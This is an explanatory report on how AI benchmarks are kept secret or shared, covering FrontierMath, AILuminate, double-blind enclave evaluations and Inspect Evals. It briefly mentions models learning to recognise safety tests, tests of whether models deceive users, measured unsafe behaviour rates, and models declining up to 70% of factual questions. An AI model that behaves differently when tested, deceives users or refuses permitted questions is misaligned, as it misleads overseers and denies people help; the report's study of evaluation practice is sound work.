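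Many of the mathematicians did not know they were writing questions for an AI company. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI told only some of them and did not name OpenAI. Few people can write questions this hard, so losing their trust could make the next benchmark more expensive or worse.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI commented on the LessWrong post that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. OpenAI staff said the company had not used it to guide the development of o3. One contributor replied that even a written promise would be hard to check, and people often train on data without noticing.

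Epoch AI's main safeguard is a held-out set, but this was still unfinished when OpenAI announced o3's score. Glazer thought the score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. By the time of GPT-5.4, the access was as follows, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

| Private problems | Total | OpenAI has question and solution | OpenAI has question only | OpenAI has neither |
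|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

OpenAI therefore had solutions to 78% of the private problems. The 53 problems in the "question only" column are only partly protected, because a company with strong mathematicians or a strong model could solve many of them itself.

### Did access raise OpenAI's scores?

If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions it has. Epoch AI has published this comparison for several models, including GPT-5 Pro in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*:

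| Model | Problems | Solved, OpenAI has solutions | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI reasonably concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro's results showed no evidence of overfitting, but the Tier 4 comparison is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks. If the held-out problems and the others were equally hard for the model, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems are therefore probably easier, which could hide a modest advantage on the others.

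On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored about ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI notes that this gap is not statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 25 points, so the result is compatible with no advantage or a large one. A better check would include models from companies that have never had access. If Anthropic's models showed the same gap, the cause would be the difficulty of the problems.

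More recent scores give less reason for suspicion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Tier 4 scores of 97.6% for that model and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which correspond to 40 and 36 of the 41 private problems in the corrected version. Claude achieved its score although Anthropic had no access to the questions. Astra missed only one problem, so it must have solved nearly all the held-out ones.

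FrontierMath is now close to saturation. The best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The corrections probably account for some of the rise, because a model gets no credit for solving a problem whose reference answer is wrong. But most of the rise must be real progress, which secrecy could not have prevented. The benchmark lasted less than two years, not much longer than SWE-bench Verified.

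A benchmark can avoid both secrecy and saturation by asking questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of unsolved problems for which a program can check a proposed solution. There is no answer key to leak, so developers could all have the same questions without spoiling the test. But each problem is useful as a test only until someone publishes a solution, and most abilities that developers need to test, such as fixing ordinary bugs, can't be tested this way.

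### Why a developer keeps a test to itself

The most important reason is that a good test helps a company improve its models. If a developer has the questions and tries 20 small changes to its training method, it can test a small model after each change and keep the changes that help. A competitor that gets one score per release learns how good its finished model is, but not which changes made it better. Commenters on the LessWrong post made this argument about FrontierMath, and some therefore considered a promise not to train on the questions largely irrelevant.

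Choosing the version with the highest score can also inflate that score slightly. If 20 versions of a model are equally good and each has a 30% chance of solving any of 237 problems, the luckiest will score about 36%. But a developer gains much more from changes that really improve the model. These also raise its score on held-out questions, so a held-out set cannot detect or remove this advantage.

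A private test also reveals what a company is working on. A rival that received 2,000 questions about insurance claims could guess the company's next product. Barber and Denain interviewed or corresponded with 18 people at frontier developers, smaller AI companies and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter. They report that confidentiality is one reason developers build tasks themselves.

Test questions can also become training material. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful strategies more likely. Training tasks and benchmarks both need a prompt, a grader and often a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. If a company shares its best test with a rival, the rival may therefore be able to train a model on it.

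The money a rival would save is a weak reason to withhold a single benchmark. A commenter on the LessWrong post used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The estimate assumes about 1,000 problems, so the original 300 may have cost less. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development at around $19 billion. Even $2 million is about 0.01% of that, so saving a rival this amount would make almost no difference to the competition between them.

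### The price of keeping tasks from rivals

Developers spend much more on training tasks than on benchmarks. An employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments within a year. Actual spending at that point seems to have been much lower. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's annual spending with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments in the tens of millions of dollars, with three- to fivefold growth likely into 2026.

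Barber and Denain's interviewees gave these prices:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

Some suppliers sell the same material to several developers, which is central provision by a private company. If five developers each commissioned a copy of Slack for $300,000, the total cost would be $1.5 million. A supplier could build one copy for $300,000 and sell it to all five. That copy would be a club good, available only to paying customers.

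Developers can also pay to be the only customer, and some evidently think it is worth the higher price. Two founders of supply companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. If a developer wanted 500 tasks at a non-exclusive price of $1,000 each, exclusivity would raise the total from $500,000 to between $2 million and $2.5 million.

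The size of the premium for exclusivity also suggests how widely tasks are shared. A supplier that sells a task exclusively gives up its other sales, so it should ask for roughly what all its customers would have paid. A price four to five times higher would make sense if a typical shared task had four or five buyers. This inference rests on only two people's figures, and suppliers may instead charge more to customers who care about secrecy. The share of sales that are exclusive would measure duplicated work much better, but suppliers do not publish it.

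SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* explains that AI companies have outsourced much of this work because copying websites is slow, routine programming. Outsourcing makes sharing easier because the supplier can sell the result to other developers. But one founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently moved substantially more of the work in-house.

Duplicated training tasks are also less wasteful than duplicated tests. Mechanize, a supplier, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. Sharing a $1,000 task between two companies therefore saves the second company less than a third of the total cost of buying the task and training on it. Developers also want many varied tasks, so two companies that write separate sets of spreadsheet exercises may each produce something useful to the other.

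### Reasons to share

A company's score on its own secret test does little to persuade customers, because nobody else can check whether the test is fair. OpenAI's o3 result impressed people partly because they thought an independent organisation controlled FrontierMath, and they found it less convincing once they learned that OpenAI owned the questions. A developer with a good model therefore benefits from a test that its rivals and customers trust.

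Safety tests should be easier for developers to share than tests of coding or mathematics. A company gains few customers by being the only one that can detect whether a model deceives its users, and a serious accident at one company could bring public anger and regulation on all of them.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra suggests that commercial advantage is not the only reason developers keep tests private. At least four of the six results in its table of alignment tests, which measure whether a model stays within its instructions and tells the truth, come from tests labelled "internal", compared with only about five of the other 34 results. One announcement is a small sample, and OpenAI may have good reasons for secrecy, since a safety test is less informative if models learn to recognise it.

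OpenAI did run one of these internal tests on Anthropic's models. GPT-6 Astra behaved unsafely in 2.4% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5%. Anthropic can't learn much from the 9.5% figure unless it can see which tasks its model failed.

GDPval, a benchmark of professional work that OpenAI released in September 2025, is a partial exception to this secrecy. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or planning a patient's care. OpenAI published 220 of them with a free automated grader and kept the other 1,100 private. An average task takes an expert about seven hours, so a user that would otherwise have made a similar test saves about 1,500 hours on the reference answers alone. In OpenAI's first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 beat all of OpenAI's models, which made the test's fairness more credible.

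Publishing a sixth of the tasks is a sensible compromise. Competitors can see what kind of work the test covers and use the public tasks every day, while OpenAI keeps the other five-sixths private, where they cannot leak in the same way. But OpenAI also keeps most of its advantage, because competitors cannot use the private tasks.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. On one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but made more mistakes.

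Each company learned something from tests it had not built, and neither had to publish its questions. But the exchange saved little work, because neither could run the other's tests on its next model. Each company's questions also passed through the other's servers, which required some trust.

### Handing private tests to an independent runner

In a more permanent arrangement, developers would give their internal tests to outside organisations, which would run them on every company's models and publish only the scores. Under one proposal, developers would submit a new model at least a week before release. Developers, governments and donors would jointly pay for the testing, but developers would have no seats on the testers' boards.

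FrontierMath already works partly like this. Epoch AI runs the models of OpenAI's rivals on questions that OpenAI owns, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI among its collaborations. Its experience suggests that, besides holding the questions, an independent runner should add new ones that the owner has never seen, because the developer that wrote a test can practise on it as often as it likes. The runner also needs money and permission to check the old questions. *Funders* lists OpenAI as Epoch AI's partner in a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data, so a company with a stake in the scores was involved in the repairs.

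Developers could also cherry-pick the tests they hand over, as they can with the benchmarks in their announcements. The organization running the tests could ask for a full list of a company's tests and choose from it, but the list would reveal the company's priorities. Fixed categories might work better. If every company had to supply one test of resistance to misuse, for example, the organization could use all of them on every model, and no company could choose a category that suited it.

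The tested developer may also see the questions. When a runner sends them to a model on the developer's servers, the developer could in principle find them in its logs. Some developers offer access without stored logs, and a secure enclave could give stronger protection to both sides. Exchanging plans directly might raise antitrust questions for competing developers, but they would not have to do so because the runner would deal with each one separately.

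The proposal would save developers only a little work, because one score per release can't replace the tests they run every day. The saving could still exceed the cost, because the tests already exist. Suppose, with invented figures, that four rivals would each spend $1 million building a similar test, and that the runner's scores replace a tenth of that work, saving $400,000 in total. If the runner spends $200,000 checking and running the test, and each rival spends $20,000 taking part, the net saving is $120,000. If someone also had to spend $1 million writing the test, the arrangement would lose $880,000.

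A trustworthy comparison of finished models would help customers and regulators more than developers. Customers and regulators rarely need to know which of 20 training changes worked, and the comparison could replace much of the testing they now do themselves. They could also give developers a reason to take part. A government or large company that buys AI models could refuse to consider any model without an independent score, and losing such a contract would hurt a developer far more than letting a rival use its test.

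## AILuminate: a shared benchmark with hidden questions

AILuminate tests how chatbots respond to dangerous or inappropriate requests. It belongs to MLCommons, an industry consortium, whereas OpenAI owns most of FrontierMath's questions. MLCommons publishes half of the test prompts for practice and keeps the other half for an official test that it runs itself.

Under US tax law, MLCommons is a non-profit business association. According to its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, sponsors support AILuminate and a working group drawn from many organisations builds it. These organisations include Amazon and Anthropic, which develop models, along with consultancies, a US national laboratory and AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Developers are probably more willing to accept a grade if their own staff helped to define what counts as a dangerous answer, but they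 also have an interest in definitions that make it easy for their models to score well.

### Prompts and grades

AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. Of these, 12,000 are public for practice and 12,000 are private for the official test. English and French came first, and MLCommons lists Chinese and Hindi as in development. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) also describes a reserve set of prompts that no model has ever processed. Outside suppliers produced these prompts under strict confidentiality rules, and MLCommons did not share them widely even within the working group.

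In the official test, MLCommons gives the private prompts to a chatbot. A group of AI models tuned for the purpose then judges the responses. MLCommons publishes an overall grade and a separate grade for each type of hazard.

The hazard definitions are fairly mechanical. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* counts medical, legal, financial or electoral advice as a violation if it comes without a disclaimer. If a user asks whether it is safe to take a certain painkiller with wine, "Yes, that's fine" is a violation, but the same answer probably isn't if it also suggests asking a pharmacist. Because the definition is public, a developer could improve its grade by adding a disclaimer to every answer, even with the prompts hidden.

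The automatic graders also make mistakes, and MLCommons warns that this is partly why results vary considerably. If a chatbot breaks the rules in 1% of its responses and the graders wrongly flag 1% of the acceptable ones, its measured rate is about 2%. An equally safe chatbot whose writing style confuses the graders less could look twice as safe. MLCommons also says that a good result means only that the test found no critical weaknesses, not that the model is safe.

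Different people can use different parts of AILuminate:

| Material | Who can use it | Work it can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard definitions | Anyone | Deciding what counts as a dangerous answer |
| Practice prompts | Anyone | Writing prompts for everyday testing |
| Official prompts | MLCommons | Part of a customer's own safety testing |
| Reserve prompts | MLCommons and testers it chooses | Writing new prompts for a special test |
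| Published grades | Anyone | Running the test again to compare chatbots |

MLCommons says a company that advertises its official grade must name the language, the benchmark version and the system MLCommons tested, and state when it looked up the result. This makes it harder to pass off a practice score as an official one.

MLCommons can also reuse its own work. Its draft jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much worse a chatbot behaves when users try to trick it into ignoring its safeguards, keeps AILuminate's hazard categories and grading method. A company starting from nothing would have to develop both.

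### What the hidden half is for

The practice prompts are a public good, except that they become less useful as a test when developers train on them. The official test is a club good because MLCommons can refuse to run it, and grading one more chatbot leaves it available for others. It is an unusual club good because the companies that benefit share a testing service rather than a dataset, and never see the questions.

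Whether prompts are public or hidden makes a large difference to how much work they save. Suppose that writing and checking a prompt takes ten minutes, so 12,000 prompts take 2,000 hours. If five developers would each have written such a set, the public half takes 2,000 hours to produce and saves them 10,000. The hidden half takes another 2,000 hours, but developers get only grades from it. If a grade replaces a tenth of the work of writing their own tests, the five developers save 1,000 hours in total, half the time spent producing the hidden prompts.

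So the hidden half has to be justified by its other benefits. It gives customers a grade that is harder to game, and comparing the two halves can reveal whether a developer has tuned its chatbot to the practice prompts. If a chatbot breaks the rules on 0.5% of the practice prompts and 1% of the official ones, the gap is about 4.5 times its standard error. If the two sets are equally difficult, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. With only 200 prompts in each set, chance could easily produce the same gap.

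### Who sees the questions during the test

AILuminate has the same weakness as FrontierMath. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to trust the developer not to store the prompts.

Alternatively, the developer could give the tester its model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Weights are extremely valuable, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside tester that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

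Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. A model's owner and an evaluator have a conflict if the evaluator requires information that the owner wants to keep private. The conflict is mutual if the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private. With AILuminate, the evaluator requires the weights, which the owner wants to keep private, and the owner needs the prompts, which the evaluator wants to keep private.

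Some test makers already keep their best questions off developers' servers. Bucknall and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" set of questions from the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, not on the fully held-out set. This protects the held-out questions, but they are of little use if nobody can test the most important models on them.

Another solution is to find an institution that both sides trust. Companies submit their face recognition algorithms to NIST, for example, which runs them on images it keeps private. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast NIST's tests with SEAL, a set of private tests from the data company Scale AI. Unlike NIST, Scale sells training data to developers, so its tests might resemble the data its clients have bought.

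The UK AI Security Institute has a similar role in cybersecurity. It maintains simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests models from several developers on them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network.

### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced a test meant to protect both sides' confidential information. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the testers could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts.

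AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with prompts from AILuminate's reserve set. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops PySyft, the free software both testers used.

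The method relies on a secure enclave, which must hide data from the company that owns the computer and prove which program is running.

To hide the data, the chip creates a new encryption key whenever the enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything in the computer's memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Someone who opened the machine and read the memory would find only scrambled data.

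To prove which program is running, the chip computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key derived from numbers burned into the chip during manufacture. Before sending any prompts, the tester works out the expected fingerprint and checks that the two match. This helps only if the tester also knows that the program won't leak the prompts, so the software should be open to inspection.

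Trask and colleagues describe seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it, while the tester prepares its prompts and grading code.
2. One of them rents the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
3. Both ask the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and check it.
4. If necessary, they exchange fake versions of the model and prompts so that each can check that its code works with the other's.
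5. Both upload their real code and data through encrypted connections.
6. Each reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should get them.

The code in step 6 may contain trade secrets, so the two sides can black out parts of it. A checking program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which cannot send data out of the enclave. The tester can then be fairly confident that the code won't leak the prompts, even without knowing exactly what the code does.

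In the pilot, AVERI's prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and had its own staff judge them. OpenMined says Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. This protected the test but prevented Google from studying individual failures.

### How much trust the enclave removed

The protection was weaker than the term "double-blind" suggests. An enclave is secure if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not work together against the user. But the pilot ran on Google's cloud, and Google was also the company under test. Google's services signed and verified the report that showed AVERI what software was running.

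AVERI also could not inspect all the code, because Gemini relied on some of Google's private functions and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering work. Nor could outsiders rebuild the operating system to check that they got an identical copy, because building it requires private signing keys. Trask and colleagues disclose both limits, and AVERI knew about the private code and accepted the arrangement.

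The pilot therefore protected well against the prompts accidentally ending up in Google's logs and later in its training data. It protected less well against deliberate spying by Google, although nothing suggests this happened. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would help, but Google would then have to trust a competitor's machines with its weights.

A tester also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one that customers will use. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could swap versions between a test and a release. Encryption does not prevent a swap, so someone would still have to compare the model in the enclave with the released one.

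Trask and colleagues, who all work for organisations that took part, do not report Gemini's scores, how many prompts the testers used, how long the tests took or what they cost. They say the extra computing is minor, under 5% according to figures from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The main obstacle is the time people spend on legal agreements and code reviews.

The best evidence about that time comes from a smaller trial in 2024, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic and the UK institute used a similar procedure to test GPT-2, an old and freely available model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The computers took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the data, run the test and return the result.

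Nobody risked a secret in the 2024 trial, so it is weak evidence of whether companies would trust the method with real ones. The pilot with Gemini is better evidence, because Google and the testers risked material they wanted to protect. But a company would probably need far more than the 28 minutes with a valuable model, since that figure excludes months of negotiation between legal and security teams.

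Larger models will also be harder to test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a machine with a single NVIDIA H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just for its weights. The 2024 trial's organisers warn that the timing of messages between many chips could reveal secrets about a model even if the messages are encrypted.

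### When an enclave is worth the trouble

An enclave saves work mainly by letting a provider reuse hidden questions. Suppose MLCommons wants to test five companies four times a year with 1,000 prompts that their developers have never seen, and each prompt costs $50. Without enclaves, it could give all five companies the same prompts in one round but would need a new set for the next, which would cost $200,000 a year. With enclaves, one $50,000 set could last all year, saving $150,000. Across the 20 tests, enclaves would save money overall if each added less than $7,500 to the cost of a test.

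Legal fees alone could easily exceed that, at least the first time. For questions that cost $2,000 each, the limit rises to $300,000 per test. Enclaves therefore make most sense for expensive questions that few experts can write, or for questions that are dangerous to disclose. They are harder to justify for ordinary safety prompts, which a supplier can replace cheaply.

Governments may have the strongest reason to pay for them, since some of their tests contain classified or sensitive information. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement in March to develop ways to test models when the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential.

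### Does hiding the questions help?

Akhtar and colleagues compared 56 public text benchmarks with four private ones and found no statistically meaningful difference in saturation, which seems to suggest that keeping questions hidden achieves little.

Their index measures how close together the best models are. For a benchmark with n questions, let $s_1$ be the best model's score and $s_5$ the fifth-best model's score, both between 0 and 1. The index is:

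$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

The top of the fraction is the gap between the two models, and the bottom estimates how large a gap could arise by luck. S is close to 1 if the gap is small compared with that estimate, and close to 0 if it is large.

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 80%, R is 2 and the index is 0.02, so the benchmark separates them well. If the fifth scores 88% instead, R is about 0.45 and the index rises to 0.82. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or higher, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

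Dividing by the square root of n is unusual. Ordinary statistics would divide by n, and the gap between 90% and 88% would then be far too large to attribute to luck. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate. When they divided by n instead, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% remained in the same one of five saturation categories. The study is therefore a better guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than to how many are saturated.

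A simpler problem with the comparison between public and private benchmarks is that it includes only four private ones. If 29 of the 60 benchmarks are saturated and secrecy makes no difference, four benchmarks picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6.5% of the time. Even if none of the four private benchmarks had been highly saturated, the result would not have been statistically significant by the usual 5% standard.

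The index also isn't designed to detect leaked answers, and a leak can make a benchmark look better. Suppose the top five models all score between 80% and 82% on the 10,000 questions, which gives an index of 0.88. If one company then trains its model on the answers and the model's score rises to 90%, the index falls to 0.02, which wrongly suggests that the benchmark has become much better at telling good models apart.

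The study also found that larger tests were less saturated, but the formula partly guarantees this, since a larger n makes any given gap count for more. Older benchmarks were more saturated, with 54.5% of those over five years old reaching a high level compared with 42.9% of those under two years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself.

Evidence about particular leaks is more convincing. Truong and colleagues mention an informal test in which GPT-4 solved all ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a small sample, but luck can hardly explain such a large difference. The leaked answers to SWE-bench Verified are similar evidence.

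Hidden questions probably keep scores trustworthy, then, even though they don't prevent saturation. Saturation is less serious for a safety benchmark. If every chatbot handled nearly all of AILuminate's prompts safely, that would be good news, even though the test could no longer rank them. The test could still detect a new version that had become worse.

### Secret questions with a public method

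Truong and colleagues recommend much the same compromise as Esposito and Zhang. They would keep a benchmark's content private, including its questions, answers and scoring rules, and make its design public. The design covers what ability the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their model is the SAT, the American university admissions exam, whose publisher keeps live questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

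AILuminate comes fairly close to this, although it also publishes practice prompts and hazard definitions. These make it more useful to developers, who can also learn from them what to optimise for.

Some economists argue for hiding even the weights that a scoring rule gives to different skills. Suppose privacy counts for 90% of a safety grade and medical advice for 10%. A developer that knows this will work almost entirely on privacy. If it knows only that one of the two counts for 90%, but not which, it has a reason to work on both. However, customers would then not know what the grade meant, which is a serious drawback for a public safety test.

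Hiding the questions also does not stop a developer from taking a test repeatedly and publishing only its best result. Truong and colleagues cite reports that Meta tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest. If all 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would typically be about two standard errors above the average. A provider of a hidden test can prevent this by limiting attempts or publishing all results.

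*Benchmarking is Broken* goes further and proposes a single framework for AI testing, with common rules, a shared place to run models and one format for results. Its prototype, PeerBench, would work like a supervised exam:

- Contributors write secret questions and publish a fingerprint of them before the test, so that nobody can quietly change them later.
- Every model runs in the same sealed environment, and any company or university may enter if it pays for the computing.
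- After each round, the organisers retire a fixed share of the questions, replace them with new ones and may publish the old ones.
- Other contributors check the published questions, and a contributor whose questions are poor loses influence over the scores.

A single framework would save developers the work of connecting their models to many different tests, and customers could compare results more easily. But a mistake in the common scoring rules would affect every model, which is the usual risk of central provision. The proposal limits this risk by presenting PeerBench as an addition to open benchmarks rather than a replacement. Frontier developers would also have to put their models in somebody else's sealed environment, so PeerBench would need either their trust or something like the enclave in the Gemini pilot.

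Retiring old questions is probably the most useful part of the proposal. The Text REtrieval Conference also used new queries every year and published the old ones. If MLCommons replaced a tenth of its 12,000 official prompts every three months, it would need 4,800 new ones a year in each language, which would take 800 hours at ten minutes each. MLCommons could then reuse the retired prompts as practice material, and outsiders could check them for mistakes.

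## Inspect Evals: sharing the code that runs the tests

MLCommons can keep AILuminate's official questions secret because it runs the official test itself. An organisation that runs a benchmark on its own computers needs both the questions and working code, and the code can take weeks to prepare. Code doesn't lose its value when rivals see it, so it ought to suit central provision better than questions do.

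### The work that remains after the download

Getting a trustworthy score from a new evaluation dataset usually takes four steps:

1. Convert the tasks to the format that the harness expects.
2. Build the environment in which the model works. This is often a *container*, a package of software and files that behaves the same way on different computers.
3. Match the original prompts, tools, time limits and scoring rules.
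4. Run a model that already has a published score and check that the new score agrees.

Benchmarks for *agents*, which use tools to complete tasks in many steps, take the most work to set up. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them. SWE-bench needs a separate container for each task, WebArena needs private copies of several websites, and OSWorld needs a complete desktop computer with at least 20 gigabytes of memory per agent. GAIA comes with questions and files but no tools, so its users must build their own web search and PDF reader.

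Matching the original set-up is hard when its makers have not fully described it. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found no agent benchmark that fully disclosed its harness, mainly because the makers identified their software environments by labels whose contents can change later.

Even the way a server enforces a memory limit can affect a model's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's servers stopped a container the moment it exceeded its limit, while the leaderboard's servers let containers exceed theirs briefly. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with different limits. The model scored six percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones, which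 is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

### One benchmark, two rankings

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5's score on this benchmark rose from 42% to 95%, mostly because of a change of *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and returns the results of its actions.

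Princeton researchers had tested all models with their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, so that the comparison would be fair. When they switched to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, Opus 4.5's score rose to 78%. Corrections to the grading added the other 17 points. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives these scores from before the corrections:

| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
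|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 ranked first with one scaffold and last with the other. The exact percentages on the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page fit a test of 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's score fell by only four tasks, which may be luck. Opus 4.5's score rose by 16 tasks, which is very unlikely to be luck. The researchers were unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

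### Inspect and its library of benchmarks

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's free, general-purpose harness, which can also run a model's tools in containers. According to its documentation, a test has three main components: a dataset, a "solver" that determines how the model works on each question, and a "scorer" that marks the answer.

One example in the documentation tests whether a model can track what the characters in a story believe. The dataset contains short stories in which someone moves an object, perhaps after another character has left the room. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its answer. Another model compares the result with the reference answer. To test a different company's model, the user changes one setting in the command.

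Inspect Evals is a library of existing benchmarks that are ready to run on Inspect. The institute created it with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and Canada's Vector Institute. It had more than 70 benchmarks by mid-2025 and more than 120 by May 2026.

Arcadia Impact's autumn 2025 funding appeal, *Inspect Evals*, lists users of the library including the UK institute, CAISI, the think tank RAND, and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. In the appeal, one of the institute's staff says that CAISI built its version of the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench from the library's code. This is a clear case of one government body saving another some work.

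The evidence that frontier developers use Inspect Evals is weaker. In 2024, *Announcing Inspect Evals* counted over 50 contributors to the Inspect framework, including frontier developers. A year later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that governments, companies and academics around the world were using its tools. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, also bases its format for describing benchmarks on Inspect's. But Arcadia Impact's appeal names no frontier developer as a user of Inspect Evals, so the library has probably saved work mostly for outside testers so far.

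### Five weeks to port a benchmark

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the library's maintainers chose and rewrote benchmarks. They preferred tests that were well cited, came from credible groups, were still hard for frontier models, produced different scores for those models and had published results for comparison. They also favoured agent tasks over simple questions, and looked for tests of abilities that the library covered poorly.

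Volunteers did much of the work, in groups of five to ten engineers who worked for five weeks under one project manager. Each volunteer first wrote a plan covering the benchmark's scope, scoring and checks, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed. The volunteers then wrote the code and tested each other's in pairs. Someone also read the logs to check that a model or a person could complete the tasks, since a broken tool can make a model seem less capable than it is.

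Finally, the new version had to match the published score to within 5%. Mismatches were fairly common because the original researchers had not published details such as the exact model settings. The maintainers had to investigate each mismatch and repeat manual tests whenever the code changed.

Running a complete benchmark can be expensive, so volunteers often used a random sample that cost at most $100 or covered 10% to 20% of the questions, which makes the check unreliable. If a model's true score is 50% and a volunteer runs 100 questions, correct code will give a score more than five percentage points off about a quarter of the time. Agents' scores vary even between full runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

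A central library can run better checks than any one user, because it needs to do them only once. It is less clear whether Inspect Evals did them well enough. Staff at the UK institute and CAISI told Arcadia Impact that they did not fully trust the library's versions and ran their own quality checks, which duplicated effort.

### Wrapping a benchmark once

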